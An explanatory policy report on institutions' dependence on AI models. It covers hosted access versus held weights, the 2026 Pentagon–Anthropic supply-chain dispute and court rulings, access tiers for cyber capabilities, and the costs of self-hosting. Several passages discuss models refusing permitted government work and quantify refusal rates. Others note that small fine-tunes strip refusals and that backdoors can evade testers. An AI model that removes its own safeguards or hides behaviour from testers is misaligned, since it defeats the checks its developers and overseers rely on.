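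In June, many customers could still use Anthropic's older Claude Opus 4.8 instead of switching to another company. Chris Willis of the software company Domo warns in TechTarget's *Anthropic models' foreign national ban exposes AI dependency risks* that switching is easy for commodity tasks but hard when a model has a unique ability. The customers who pay most for the strongest model may therefore have the fewest alternatives.

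A backup also needs preparation. Donna Wilczek of Basware, an invoicing software company, advises firms to list every place they use AI and the model called there. Greenberg Traurig recommends checking whether any tool could still call a suspended model through an old name or an automatic fallback. Its lawyers also point out that the replacement may need its own review under the customer's data rules. An organisation should do that review in advance and send the backup a small share of real requests each week to make sure it works.

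### Weights held in escrow

Software buyers have long used escrow to protect themselves against a supplier's collapse. The supplier deposits its source code with a neutral company, which gives it to the customer if a listed event, such as bankruptcy, occurs. In principle, a model's developer could deposit the weights in the same way.

The deposit would have to include the code that runs the model, the vocabulary and a set of test prompts with expected results. The escrow company should start the model from these files at least once a year to find any missing files before the customer needs them. The customer also needs a licence to use the weights after release and access to enough GPUs to run them.

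Developers have good reasons to refuse to deposit their weights in escrow. The escrow company becomes another target for thieves, and it would need a new deposit for every version. A partial safeguard is to encrypt the files and divide the key between the developer, the customer and the escrow company, so that any two of them can open the files. Anthropic promised in November 2025 to preserve the weights of its publicly released models for as long as the company exists. That makes a later deposit possible but doesn't give customers a right to one.

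Escrow protects best against the developer's bankruptcy or the model's retirement, and less well against a government. If the escrow company is in the United States, handing the weights to a foreign ministry is an export, and an order like the one in June would forbid it without a licence. Keeping the deposit in the ministry's country helps, but the June order also covered transfers within a country. American authorities could not physically stop such a handover, but they could punish a developer or escrow company with business in the United States.

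### Which promises survive a government order

| Promise | Can the provider keep it? | Can a government override it? |
|---|---|---|
| Six months' notice before retirement | Yes | Yes, as in June, when customers got none |
| A pinned version that stays unchanged until a fixed date | Yes, if the contract defines "unchanged" | Yes, by stopping the model |
| Dedicated capacity after retirement | Yes | Yes |
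| No cut-off after a change of ownership | Yes | Yes |
| Release of weights from escrow | Yes, if the developer made a complete deposit | Yes, though this is harder once the files are abroad |
| Continued service despite an export order | No | Yes |

The provider cannot promise to break its own country's law, but it can promise to notify the customer within hours, apply for a licence that covers the customer, and refund prepaid fees. A large customer could also ask the provider to record which of its users are American and which are foreign. Anthropic switched off everyone because it could not separate the two groups, so such a record might keep part of the service running, though it would not help a foreign ministry.

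### What a holder of the weights keeps

Someone who has downloaded an open-weight model can keep using it even if the developer withdraws it, goes bankrupt or receives a government order. Their copy also stays as it was when they tested it. Its outputs can still differ slightly if they change the GPUs or the software that runs the model, but they choose when to do that.

The same copy receives no updates. It has no information about events after its training, and new jailbreaks keep working until its holder adds a filter or retrains it. It also falls behind newer models. Anyone who kept a copy of Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta published in July 2024, can still run it, but much smaller recent models outperform it on many tasks. The holder can download a newer open model when one appears and test it for as long as necessary before switching.

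A state that holds a closed model under contract is less secure. The developer's government could order the company to stop supplying fixes and new versions, or to demand the weights back. The state could keep running the model if it had everything it needed on its own hardware, though perhaps in breach of the contract. Google's air-gapped racks would also keep working, unlike its single server, but could run short of updates and spare parts.

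Hosted access with a pinned version and dedicated capacity provides much of the stability of holding the weights for as long as the contract lasts, but it does not protect against a government order. A customer can limit the harm from such an order by keeping an open-weight model installed and tested as a backup, even if it is weaker than the hosted one.

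## Running military, intelligence and cyber-defence workloads

Like many other customers, armed forces and intelligence services want fast answers, a stable model and control over their data. Their work adds five requirements that ordinary hosted access often fails to meet.

| Requirement | Example | How hosted access can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Classified networks | Analysts work on computers with no link to the internet | They cannot reach the provider's servers |
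| Freedom to choose the use | A commander wants drones to pick and attack targets without a person deciding | The provider's contract forbids it |
| A model that does not refuse | A chemical defence team asks how a nerve agent spreads | The model declines, even if the contract allows the work |
| Secrecy of the task | Planners ask about the defences of one particular port | The requests reveal the plan |
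| Certainty in a crisis | A headquarters relies on the model in the first hours of a war | The provider or its government can stop the service |

An air-gapped installation can put a strong closed model on a classified network and keep requests from reaching the provider. The other requirements are harder to meet because they depend on what the provider permits and how it trained the model. A dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic tested all five requirements.

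### Contracts, filters and trained refusals

A provider can limit a customer's use of a model in three ways. A usage policy lists purposes the customer agrees not to use the model for. A filter is separate software that checks requests and answers and can block them. Refusal training teaches the model to decline certain requests, so this limit is part of the weights.

*Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), by Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, describes how Anthropic used all three. American intelligence and defence agencies have used Anthropic's model, Claude, since 2024. In March 2025 the Pentagon began using Claude Gov, a set of models for national security customers.

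| Limit | Ordinary Claude | Claude Gov on Pentagon systems | Who can remove it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usage policy | Full list of forbidden uses | Shorter list | Anthropic, by agreeing to different terms |
| Filter | Detects harmful requests and sometimes intervenes | Records a risk score that Anthropic cannot see, and cannot intervene | Whoever controls the software around the model |
| Refusal training | In the weights | In the weights, adapted to government work | Anthropic, by training a new version, or anyone who holds the weights and retrains them |

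In 2025, ordinary Claude declined some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the federal public health agency. An agency that studies epidemics may well ask questions that resemble those of someone planning to cause one. Anthropic worked with its partners and the government to solve the problem, and Lin found no sign that the CDC was dissatisfied with the result.

An intelligence service would find it harder to get a refusal fixed, because it has to tell the provider what kind of request failed, and that can reveal what it is working on.

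Rare refusals also add up when a model works as an agent. If it wrongly refuses one step in 1,000 and a task takes 200 steps, the chance that at least one step fails is

1 − 0.999^200 = 18%

To keep that chance below 1%, the model can refuse no more than about one step in 20,000. A tester who sees no refusals in n requests can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 3/n, so confirming such a low rate takes some 60,000 test requests that resemble the real work. An army can run those tests on its own isolated copy, and the result holds until the army installs a new version. It can also have the software pass a refused step to a second model, which takes less work than trying to eliminate every refusal.

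### The agreement and the ultimatum

In July 2025 the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic already had a Top Secret facility clearance, granted after 18 months of vetting. By January 2026 its policy for the Pentagon allowed offensive cyber operations, foreign intelligence analysis and some intelligence collection. The policy had always excluded mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

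In autumn 2025 the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform. The Pentagon demanded the right to use the model "for all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its remaining restrictions but kept the two exclusions. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote to Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing. He also argued that existing law did not anticipate the surveillance that AI makes possible. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

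On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that every Pentagon contract for AI services include an "any lawful use" clause, so the demand no longer concerned Anthropic alone. He met Amodei on 24 February, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. If it refused, he would designate the company a supply chain risk, a label meant for suppliers who might sabotage military systems. He might instead invoke the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what national defence requires. The threats were contradictory, because the second implied that the military needed the model the first treated as a danger. Amodei refused publicly on 26 February.

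Accounts of the case date the designation to either February or March because Hegseth announced it several days before he made it legally effective.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 27 February | President Trump orders all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for the Pentagon and others. Hegseth announces the designation and forbids military contractors to do any business with Anthropic |
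| 2 March | Michael finishes a four-page memo justifying the designation |
| 3 March | Date of Hegseth's formal decision |
| 4 March | Anthropic receives the official letter |
| 5 March | The Pentagon's chief information officer orders its components to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days |

On the morning of 4 March, Michael was still sending Amodei contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here." Lin found this hard to reconcile with Michael's memo from two days earlier, which called Anthropic an unacceptable threat.

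The 180 days ended on 1 September if counted from the order, but Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* gives the deadline as 30 September. The military kept using Claude in the meantime. Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), citing CNBC, reports that the military used Anthropic's models to support American operations in the Iran war after the talks had collapsed.

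Michael told CNBC on 20 November that the Pentagon was not using Claude for "war activities" or for anything Anthropic refuses to allow. He complained that the company forbids battlefield management and weapons development. That ban is much broader than the two exclusions Lin described, and she found that Anthropic had offered to lift most of its other restrictions.

### Whether Anthropic could interfere with an installed model

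Michael wrote in his memo that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation, and warned that the model could "degrade as new data is introduced" by the company. He wrote that the Pentagon would be operating "a black box controlled by a hostile party".

Anthropic replied in a filing to the federal appeals court in Washington that it had no "kill switch" and could not see how the Pentagon used the model, according to Axios' *Anthropic*. In the San Francisco case, Lin found that nobody had rebutted the company's evidence on these points:

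- An installed model is static. It does not learn from use or change by itself.
- Anthropic cannot log in to it, alter it or shut it down, and cannot read the Pentagon's prompts.
- Anthropic cannot update Claude as companies update ordinary software. It has to train a new model, which replaces the old one completely.
- Before a new model goes into use, cloud companies and the Pentagon test its security and its answers, without Anthropic's supervision.

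By the summer, the government's lawyers had largely stopped relying on the claim of remote access. They also accepted that Claude was no riskier than any other model whose workings outsiders cannot inspect. Their remaining argument was that Anthropic could secretly change a model before delivering it.

That is technically possible without a remote connection. The change could be a backdoor, which testers who see only the model's answers tend to miss. But the Pentagon would face the same risk with a closed model from any other company. The government produced no evidence that Anthropic had ever done this, and did not claim that its audit of the company's technology had found tampering. The Pentagon also decides when to install a new version, so it could keep the one it had already tested.

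### Two laws and two rulings

Hegseth had used two laws for the designation, and challenges under them went to different courts. Lin temporarily blocked the government's measures on 26 March. On 8 April the D.C. Circuit appeals court refused to suspend the designation under the second law, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). The judges weighed financial harm to one company against court interference in how the military obtains AI during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

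The final rulings in the two cases also differed.

| | District court in San Francisco | D.C. Circuit in Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Date | 27 August 2026 | 25 September 2026 |
| Law | Section 3252, on defence procurement | Section 4713, part of a 2018 law on supply chain security |
| Whose conduct can create a risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Did the government punish Anthropic for its public statements? | Yes | No |
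| Effect of failing to give advance notice | Violated Anthropic's constitutional rights | Harmless error |
| Result | Designation struck down | Designation upheld, 2–1 |

Lin read the statute before her as a protection against hidden sabotage. She wrote that the government had not explained why a supplier that argued openly over contract terms would turn to sabotage. The Pentagon had also told Congress that no milder measure would work, without saying which ones it had considered. She left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier through its normal procedures.

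In Washington, Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, based the decision on refusal training. Anthropic had acknowledged that it builds restrictions into Claude to prevent some tasks, and these had more than once stopped Claude from doing what government users asked, according to Stanciuc's *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (2026). Katsas concluded that the Pentagon reasonably feared Anthropic might design Claude to block work the Pentagon considered authorised and necessary. The majority did not doubt Anthropic's good intentions but held that the law depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). On this reading, a company's training methods can create a risk even if it has no access to the model after delivery.

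Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes the majority's warning about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during military operations. The majority was right that isolating a model does not remove its refusals, but a refusal ends one request, and the model continues to accept others. The Pentagon had a copy of Claude that did not change, so it could have measured how often Claude refused the department's typical requests. That rate would have been better evidence of the danger than the few past incidents.

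Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. Anthropic cited her opinion in its 13 October request for a rehearing, according to The Vanguard's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. The company argues that the majority turned a law against hostile foreign actors into one that "presumptively reaches every government contractor". This argument is somewhat persuasive for the AI market, because the other leading developers also train their models to refuse some requests.

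The government opposed rehearing on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would rehear the case, citing three major cases since 2018 in which it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive.

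For now, the Pentagon can remove Claude from its systems and forbid contractors to use it in work for the department. Contractors can still use it in their other business, and the D.C. Circuit's ruling does not bar other federal agencies from using it.

### What the isolated copy gave the Pentagon

Claude Gov on the Pentagon's systems was a form of dedicated instance, more isolated than most customers can get. It made up for some of what customers lose by using hosted models, but not all of it.

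| Requirement | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Classified networks | Recovered | The model ran inside the Pentagon's own environment |
| Secrecy of the task | Largely recovered | Anthropic could not read prompts, though requests for fixes or exceptions could reveal a task |
| Certainty in a crisis | Partly recovered | Anthropic could not stop the installed version but could decline to supply a new one |
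| A model that does not refuse | Partly recovered | Claude Gov suited government work better, but only Anthropic could retrain it |
| Freedom to choose the use | Not recovered | The contract still excluded two uses |

Anthropic had no technical way to enforce its usage policy on the installed model. The Pentagon could probably have used Claude for a forbidden purpose without the company finding out, unless the model refused. But the Pentagon wanted the legal right to do so, which isolating the model could not provide. Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, said in April that the military needs "full access" to models it builds into sensitive systems, according to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology.

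The two sides also disagreed about exceptions to the policy. Michael said that at a meeting on 4 December 2025, Anthropic's leaders told the Pentagon it would have to call the company in real time to obtain one. He treated this as a demand for a role in operational decisions. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any such role beyond its usage policy. Such an arrangement could cause problems even with a willing provider, because someone there would have to be available at any hour and would learn about a secret operation. A state should therefore agree on categories of exceptions in advance, in a classified annex to the contract if necessary.

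Someone who holds the weights and is allowed to change them can remove many refusals with a small amount of fine-tuning. They should then repeat their other tests, because fine-tuning can also change behaviour they wanted to keep. A state that receives closed weights under contract would still be bound by any usage policy it had signed, and would need permission to retrain the model.

Some open-weight licences also restrict military use. Meta's terms for its Llama models prohibited it until November 2024, when the company made an exception for American national security agencies and their contractors. It later extended the exception to certain allies. DeepSeek published R1 under the MIT licence, which does not limit what people may use the model for. But a defence ministry may be reluctant to put a Chinese model on a classified network, since the model could contain hidden behaviour that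 tests would miss.

### States outside the provider's country

The Pentagon could threaten Anthropic with American law and had other American suppliers to turn to. A foreign defence ministry has much less leverage over an American provider.

A provider can withdraw hosted services from a military customer, as Microsoft did with some of its services to Israel in 2025. On 6 August, the Guardian, +972 Magazine and the Hebrew-language site Local Call reported that Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's Azure cloud, mostly in the Netherlands. Microsoft's terms forbid the mass surveillance of civilians. Seven weeks later Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, announced that the company had found evidence supporting parts of the report and had disabled certain storage and AI services for a unit of the Israeli defence ministry.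 The ministry kept its other Microsoft services, including cybersecurity.

Smith said the company had not read the customer's content during its review. It had relied largely on its own business records, such as financial statements and internal messages. Customer-held encryption keys would not have prevented the review, because a provider always knows which services a customer buys and how much it uses them.

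According to the Guardian, the unit moved the recordings out of the Netherlands within days of the first report, before Microsoft acted. Stored files are easy to move, but a unit that had spent a year tuning a hosted model would have lost the tuned model and kept only its training examples.

One of Anthropic's two exclusions in the Pentagon dispute protected Americans from mass surveillance, but the same policy allowed the Pentagon to analyse foreign intelligence. Citizens of other countries therefore cannot rely on that exclusion. Anthropic built Claude Gov for American national security customers, so a foreign ministry that buys Claude should expect the ordinary version, with the kind of refusals the CDC encountered, unless it negotiates something else.

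A foreign state can ask the provider to list the military and intelligence work it permits, and to give the state notice and a chance to respond before enforcing the policy. The state should also ask whether journalists' reports alone can start a review. A provider will probably keep the right to act quickly when it sees a serious violation, so a ministry needs an alternative for any work close to the forbidden uses.

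### Cyber capabilities for approved customers

Refusals are a particular problem for cyber-defenders because repairing software and attacking it both start with finding a flaw. A model that refuses to look for flaws is of little use to a defence team, but offering this ability to everyone would also help criminals, so developers have reserved some capabilities for customers they approve.

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, which gave selected organisations access to its new Mythos model for defensive work. It had already briefed senior officials in several agencies. According to news reports cited by Lin, the National Security Agency (NSA) and NASA began deploying the model. The NSA belongs to the Pentagon, so one part of the department was adopting an Anthropic model while others were removing Claude. In May, Michael described Mythos as "a separate national security moment"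 that the government was handling across all agencies.

Anthropic made the same split in June, when it released Claude Fable 5 to the public and reserved Claude Mythos 5 for approved organisations. In September OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra Critical, the highest cyber risk level in its safety framework and one that none of its earlier models had reached. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests. OpenAI gave only a small group of testers the full functions and planned to widen access through its Daybreak programme.

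| Product | Who can use it | What the customer gets |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | Any customer | The underlying model with strong safeguards against misuse |
| Claude Mythos 5 | About 50 approved organisations in June 2026 | The same model without some of those safeguards |
| GPT-6 Astra, public version | Ordinary customers | A model that refuses advanced cyber requests |
| GPT-6 Astra, full cyber functions | Testers whom OpenAI selects | The functions withheld from the public |

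Reserved throughput doesn't unlock these functions, because it only provides more capacity for the same model. Managed fine-tuning is unlikely to help either, since providers screen training files for attempts to weaken safeguards. A customer can get the restricted functions only with approval, which can lapse. An American export order suspended it for Mythos 5's users in June 2026.

A national cyber-defence agency should apply for approval well before it needs to investigate an attack. It should ask which staff and contractors the approval covers, whether it may use the model on allied governments' systems, and how much notice it will get before the provider withdraws access. For the hours after an attack, it also needs a weaker model that it runs itself. That model can read logs and explain suspicious code even if it cannot find the most difficult flaws.

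### Whether the limits protect the public

Anthropic says its restrictions protect people who have no say in the contract. Its argument about surveillance concerns scale. An analyst who spent ten minutes on each of a million people's files would need about 95 working years, which limits how many people a government can examine closely. A model could read the same files in days. Laws that let officials collect scattered records were written when nobody had the staff to combine them all. On autonomous weapons, Amodei argued that current technology cannot handle some uses "safely and reliably", and an unreliable model would endanger civilians and American soldiers.

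Thayer (2026), of the Trump-allied think tank America First Policy Institute, sides with the Pentagon in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* and criticises Lin's ruling for giving too little weight to operational uncertainty. In his view, a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but the military cannot base its plans on a supplier that reserves control over lawful uses. The D.C. Circuit majority likewise held that the president and the secretary must balance the risks of the technology. Unlike a company, which answers mainly to its owners, they answer to voters and Congress.

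Anthropic accepts that the Pentagon makes military decisions, and it did not try to stop particular operations. An Anthropic executive asked a contractor about Claude's use in one operation, which Michael cited as evidence of interference. Before the designation, Amodei told the Pentagon that the company had no objection to that use.

The targeting exclusion depends on whether a model is reliable enough to select targets, which the developer and the military could test together. Legislators need to settle the surveillance exclusion, because tests cannot show how much surveillance of its citizens a democracy should allow. Until they do, a supplier's refusal may be one of the few checks on surveillance, though it is a weak one if competitors will take the work. Hegseth told Anthropic that he had many other suppliers who had never raised its concerns, and OpenAI announced its own agreement with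 the Pentagon within hours of the break.

The case for restricting cyber functions is stronger while only a few companies have models that can find serious software flaws, because defenders then have time to fix them before attackers get similar tools. That advantage shrinks as other developers catch up, particularly if one of them publishes the weights. Developers should therefore review these restrictions regularly. If they turn down a defence agency, they should explain what it would have to change to qualify.

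### The cost of replacing a model

If the Pentagon replaced Claude with another model, its staff would have to learn how the new model handles instructions and where it makes mistakes. For illustration, six hours of training and practice for each of 20,000 people would take 120,000 hours, or about 68 working years. This leaves out the weeks in which experienced users would work more slowly or trust answers they should have checked.

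When a model is replaced, technical staff have to rewrite prompts, reconnect tools and repeat the tests used to approve the old one. Trade associations told Lin's court that some defence contractors would have to re-engineer products that included Claude. One of Anthropic's partners, which paid the company millions of dollars a year, switched to a competitor's model for a contract with the Food and Drug Administration. A replacement may also need new security approvals, which can take much longer than the 180 days the Pentagon allowed. Anthropic's vetting for a Top Secret facility clearance took three times that long.

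A defence ministry can reduce these losses by keeping a second model cleared, installed on the same network and in regular use by a few teams. It should come from a supplier with a different usage policy, or be one whose weights the ministry holds, so that the same contract dispute cannot cut off access to both.

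## Checking whether the user could run and afford the weights

A user gives up an ability by choosing hosted access only if it could have used that ability with a copy of the weights. A ministry with no suitable server and nobody to run one could not retrain a model even if it had the weights. A user should work out what it could do with the weights before paying for control or accepting a weaker model to get it.

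Mistral Large 4 is a good test case because customers can either buy it by the token or run it themselves. Mistral previewed the model on its own service on 6 October 2026. It released the weights on 29 October, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*. The licence lets users run, modify and build on the model, but anyone who resells access to it as a service needs an agreement with Mistral (Lautier, *Mistral Large 4*). A national computing centre that charges other agencies for access would need to check whether that clause applies to it.

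### What running a frontier-sized model takes

The 4-bit version of Large 4 takes up about 610 gigabytes, and Mistral specifies four NVIDIA B200 or B300 GPUs to run it. The model leaves about 540 gigabytes for working memory on four B300s and roughly 160 on four B200s. The extra space lets the server handle more conversations at once and so process more tokens per second.

The software that runs the model is free. vLLM, a widely used open-source program, loads the weights and answers requests through an interface much like a hosted one. Older GPUs may not save money, though. vLLM's guide to Large 4's predecessor, *Mistral Large 3 675B Instruct 2512*, explains that the 4-bit version runs much faster on B200s, while on older GPUs it saves memory but is no faster than the 8-bit version. The guide recommends the 4-bit version mainly for texts under 64,000 tokens, so an office that works with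 long documents may need more GPUs.

Training a model takes far more hardware than running it. Full fine-tuning typically stores 12 bytes per weight, with 2 bytes each for the weight and its gradient and 4 bytes each for two running averages. For 1.05 trillion weights that is 12.6 terabytes, which would fill 44 B300s. A user who can afford to run Large 4 on four GPUs may therefore be unable to continue pretraining it, although low-rank adapters need much less memory.

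A service that must run day and night also needs staff. Keeping one person on duty for all 168 hours of the week takes at least five employees, allowing for leave and illness. Between them, they must know how to repair GPU servers, update the software, secure the network and test new models.

How much security the weights need depends on whose they are. In 2024 Sella Nevo and colleagues at RAND, an American research institute, defined five security levels for model weights. Level 1 should stop amateurs, level 2 professional but opportunistic attackers, and level 3 criminal syndicates and insiders. Level 4 should withstand routine operations by the most capable states, and level 5 should withstand those states' top-priority operations.

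Large 4's weights are public, so a state that holds them has to protect only its prompts and any version it has tuned on confidential documents, since a tuned version may reproduce passages from those documents. A state that receives a closed frontier model under contract has to protect the weights as well, and the developer would probably insist on one of the higher security levels.

### The break-even point

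The number of tokens at which running a model costs the same as buying access to it is

B = C / P

where C is the monthly cost of the hardware and P is the hosted price per token.

P has to be an average because input and output tokens have different prices. During the preview, Mistral listed Large 4 at $1.36 per million input tokens and $4.18 per million output tokens, but charged half. With three input tokens per output token, the list price averages $2.07 per million. Since the release of the weights, the price has been $0.70 and $2.10, which averages $1.05. *Pixtral Large 2502 API Pricing & Speed* (2026), on the price-tracking site ModelIndex, still showed this price on 20 November.

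*Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* (Sarı, 2026) gives median November rental prices for a B300 of $9.32 an hour on demand and $5.02 reserved in advance. Four B300s for a 730-hour month therefore cost $27,214 on demand or $14,658 reserved. At $1.05 per million tokens, the break-even point is 25.9 billion tokens a month on demand and 14.0 billion reserved. At the preview's list price, both break-even points would be about half as large.

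Whether one server can process that many tokens depends on its speed and how much of the time it is busy. The table shows how fast it would have to be at full load. The last column gives the cost of a million tokens on a reserved server that can process an illustrative 10,000 tokens per second.

| Share of capacity used | Speed needed to break even, on demand | Speed needed to break even, reserved | Cost per million tokens, reserved, at 10,000 tokens per second |
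|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 98,600 tokens per second | 53,100 tokens per second | $5.58 |
| 50% | 19,700 tokens per second | 10,600 tokens per second | $1.12 |
| 90% | 11,000 tokens per second | 5,900 tokens per second | $0.62 |

DeepSeek's own service gives an idea of realistic speeds. The company reported that on one day in February 2025 it processed 434 billion new tokens on an average of 227 servers with eight GPUs each, or about 22,000 tokens per second per server. Four B300s can read their memory slightly faster than eight of DeepSeek's GPUs could. But Large 4 uses more weights for each token, and DeepSeek had expert engineers and enough traffic to keep every server full, so a small operator with a single server should expect much less.

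At 10% use, no realistic server breaks even against the current price. At 50%, a reserved server comes close if it is well run. Office staff may overestimate how much they use a server, since one that is fully busy for eight hours on each of 22 working days is still idle for 76% of the month. Overnight jobs, such as summarising an archive, can fill some of that time.

Rental prices are unstable too. According to Tunguz, an investor who writes about technology, one index of B200 prices rose from $2.31 to $4.95 an hour in six weeks in the spring of 2026. Sarı could confirm availability for only 10% of B300 listings, though the rest include some whose stock is unknown. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* also describes clusters as hard to rent.

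Buying can be cheaper than renting. If an eight-GPU server costs $500,000 and lasts four years, the purchase price works out to $10,400 a month. Electricity, including cooling, adds about $2,000 a month at 15 cents per kilowatt-hour. If the server can process 20,000 tokens per second, it breaks even at 22% of capacity, which an office could reach by keeping it fully busy throughout the working day.

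Salaries change the result, because five engineers who cost $150,000 a year each add $62,500 a month, five times the cost of the server. The break-even point rises to 71 billion tokens a month, more than the 53 billion the server can process. With two servers, it is 83 billion tokens, or 79% of their combined capacity. The 5,000 officials in the earlier example would use 4.4 billion tokens a month, so a government would need about 94,000 such officials to justify the two servers on cost alone.

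Most public bodies should therefore treat holding the weights as an extra expense that buys control over where data goes, how the model behaves and how long it stays available. They can then compare the expense with what that control is worth to them.

### What the holder forgoes

Anyone who runs their own copy of a model usually has to use an open-weight one, and those trail the strongest closed models. In May 2026, Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, estimated that the best open models had lagged by an average of four months since January. On its index, which combines many test results, the gap was 8 points, about the same as the gap between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

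The gap is wider in some fields. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts it at six to seven months for cyber capabilities, in an October estimate, and at about seven months on a test of reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly. The average also leaves out the delay that builds up after the download. A holder that installs the best open model once a year, because each change requires new tests, starts four months behind and ends the year sixteen months behind.

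Mistral reports that graders in a blind comparison of answers to programming tasks preferred Large 4 to several open models, but chose Claude Opus 5.5 over it 78% of the time. Lautier notes that Large 4 ranks only fifth among open models on a broader index of general ability.

A four-month gap may matter little for everyday work. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) argues that two Chinese open-weight models, GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3, can do many of the coding and agent tasks that made Anthropic's revenue grow so fast. A ministry summarising letters would probably not notice the gap, but a team looking for unknown software flaws probably would.

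The holder also gives up the services around the model. Mistral's hosted version of Large 4 comes with built-in tools, a system for running agents, question answering over documents and discounted batch processing. A holder who wants these has to build them or install open-source equivalents, and then maintain them.

### Public institutions that run models

Public institutions that run their own models often start with an advantage, because they already have a supercomputer. GWDG, the computing centre shared by the University of Göttingen and Germany's Max Planck Society, has offered researchers a chatbot called Chat AI since 2024. It runs open-weight models on GPUs in the centre's scientific cluster, where the software that schedules physicists' simulations also starts the models. GWDG already employed people who could run such machines, so it did not have to pay for a separate chatbot team,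 as a ministry starting from nothing would.

The National Deep Inference Fabric, which lets researchers experiment on the internals of open models, gives a rough idea of what a specialised service costs. The US National Science Foundation awarded it $9 million in 2024 for development and operation. A supercomputing centre is a partner in the project, so an organisation without one would probably need more money to build the same service.

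Having a computing centre does not prove that an institution could run and afford a model's weights. *Models and Pricing*, a guide from the computing centre at Aalborg University in Denmark, shows researchers how to use Mistral's hosted service and pay by the token. The models it lists include Mistral Large 3, whose weights the university could download.

### A small state's health ministry

If a ministry's 500 officials each sent 20 requests of 2,000 tokens a day, they would use 440 million tokens a month, which would cost $462 at Large 4's hosted price. Four reserved B300s would cost 32 times as much, not counting engineers' pay, and the ministry would use less than 2% of their capacity. It would take about 30 ministries of this size to use half of it.

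This ministry gives up little by not holding frontier-sized weights, because it could not use them sensibly. If it cannot send patient records abroad, it can run a smaller model. Sarı reports that the German hosting company IONOS rents out a dedicated server with an H100 or H200 GPU for $3,990 a month and keeps the data in the EU. One such GPU can run OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b. Epoch AI scores that model at 141 on its index and GPT-5.5 at 158, so the ministry should use the smaller model for those records and a hosted model for everything else.

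The ministry could also share a larger model with the rest of the government or buy access to Large 4 from a domestic cloud company that has an agreement with Mistral, and neither option would require it to employ a night shift.

### A university laboratory

A laboratory that studies how models work cannot do most of its research through hosted access, because it needs activations and gradients. It can also afford to run the weights itself, since it does not have to keep a server running all month. Ten hours on four B300s cost $373 on demand. Spot capacity, which the cloud company can take back at any time, costs roughly 46% less for the newest generation of GPUs, and an experiment that saves its progress loses little when interrupted.

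Smaller models are often enough. Full fine-tuning of a model with eight billion weights needs about 96 gigabytes of memory at 12 bytes per weight, which fits on a single H200 at $4.61 an hour. A doctoral student could run a hundred hours of experiments for less than $500.

The laboratory gives up less if it only prompts models, for example to classify historical letters. Hosted access then gives it a stronger model for a few dollars, with nothing to maintain. It should save the model's name, the date and every answer in case the provider retires the model.

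### A defence ministry

Cost per token matters least to a defence ministry, which needs the model on a classified network whether or not the servers are busy. It would also want spare machines and a second site. At the illustrative prices used above, four eight-GPU servers cost $2 million and ten engineers cost $1.5 million a year, for a total of $8 million over four years, excluding electricity and secure buildings.

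Finding ten engineers with security clearances may be harder than finding the money. A small state's armed forces could run a smaller installation only during working hours, or share engineers with the intelligence service. If they can do neither, they will be better off with an air-gapped installation that a vendor maintains than with weights they cannot keep running.

A ministry that has the staff to run the weights loses a great deal with hosted access, because it could use nearly all the control they offer. Open models are already useful for some of its work. Epoch AI reported in October that GLM-5.3 could turn published fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks, at roughly $1,000 each, before users had received the update. A defence ministry can use the same ability to find out which of its own systems to repair first.

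Large 4 refuses 96.6% of malicious cyber requests in Mistral's tests, but the licence allows the ministry to retrain it. To do that, the ministry would need its own engineers and more GPUs than it needs to run the model. The strongest closed models would still be months ahead in cyber work. To hold the weights of one of those, the ministry would have to convince the developer that it can protect them from other states.
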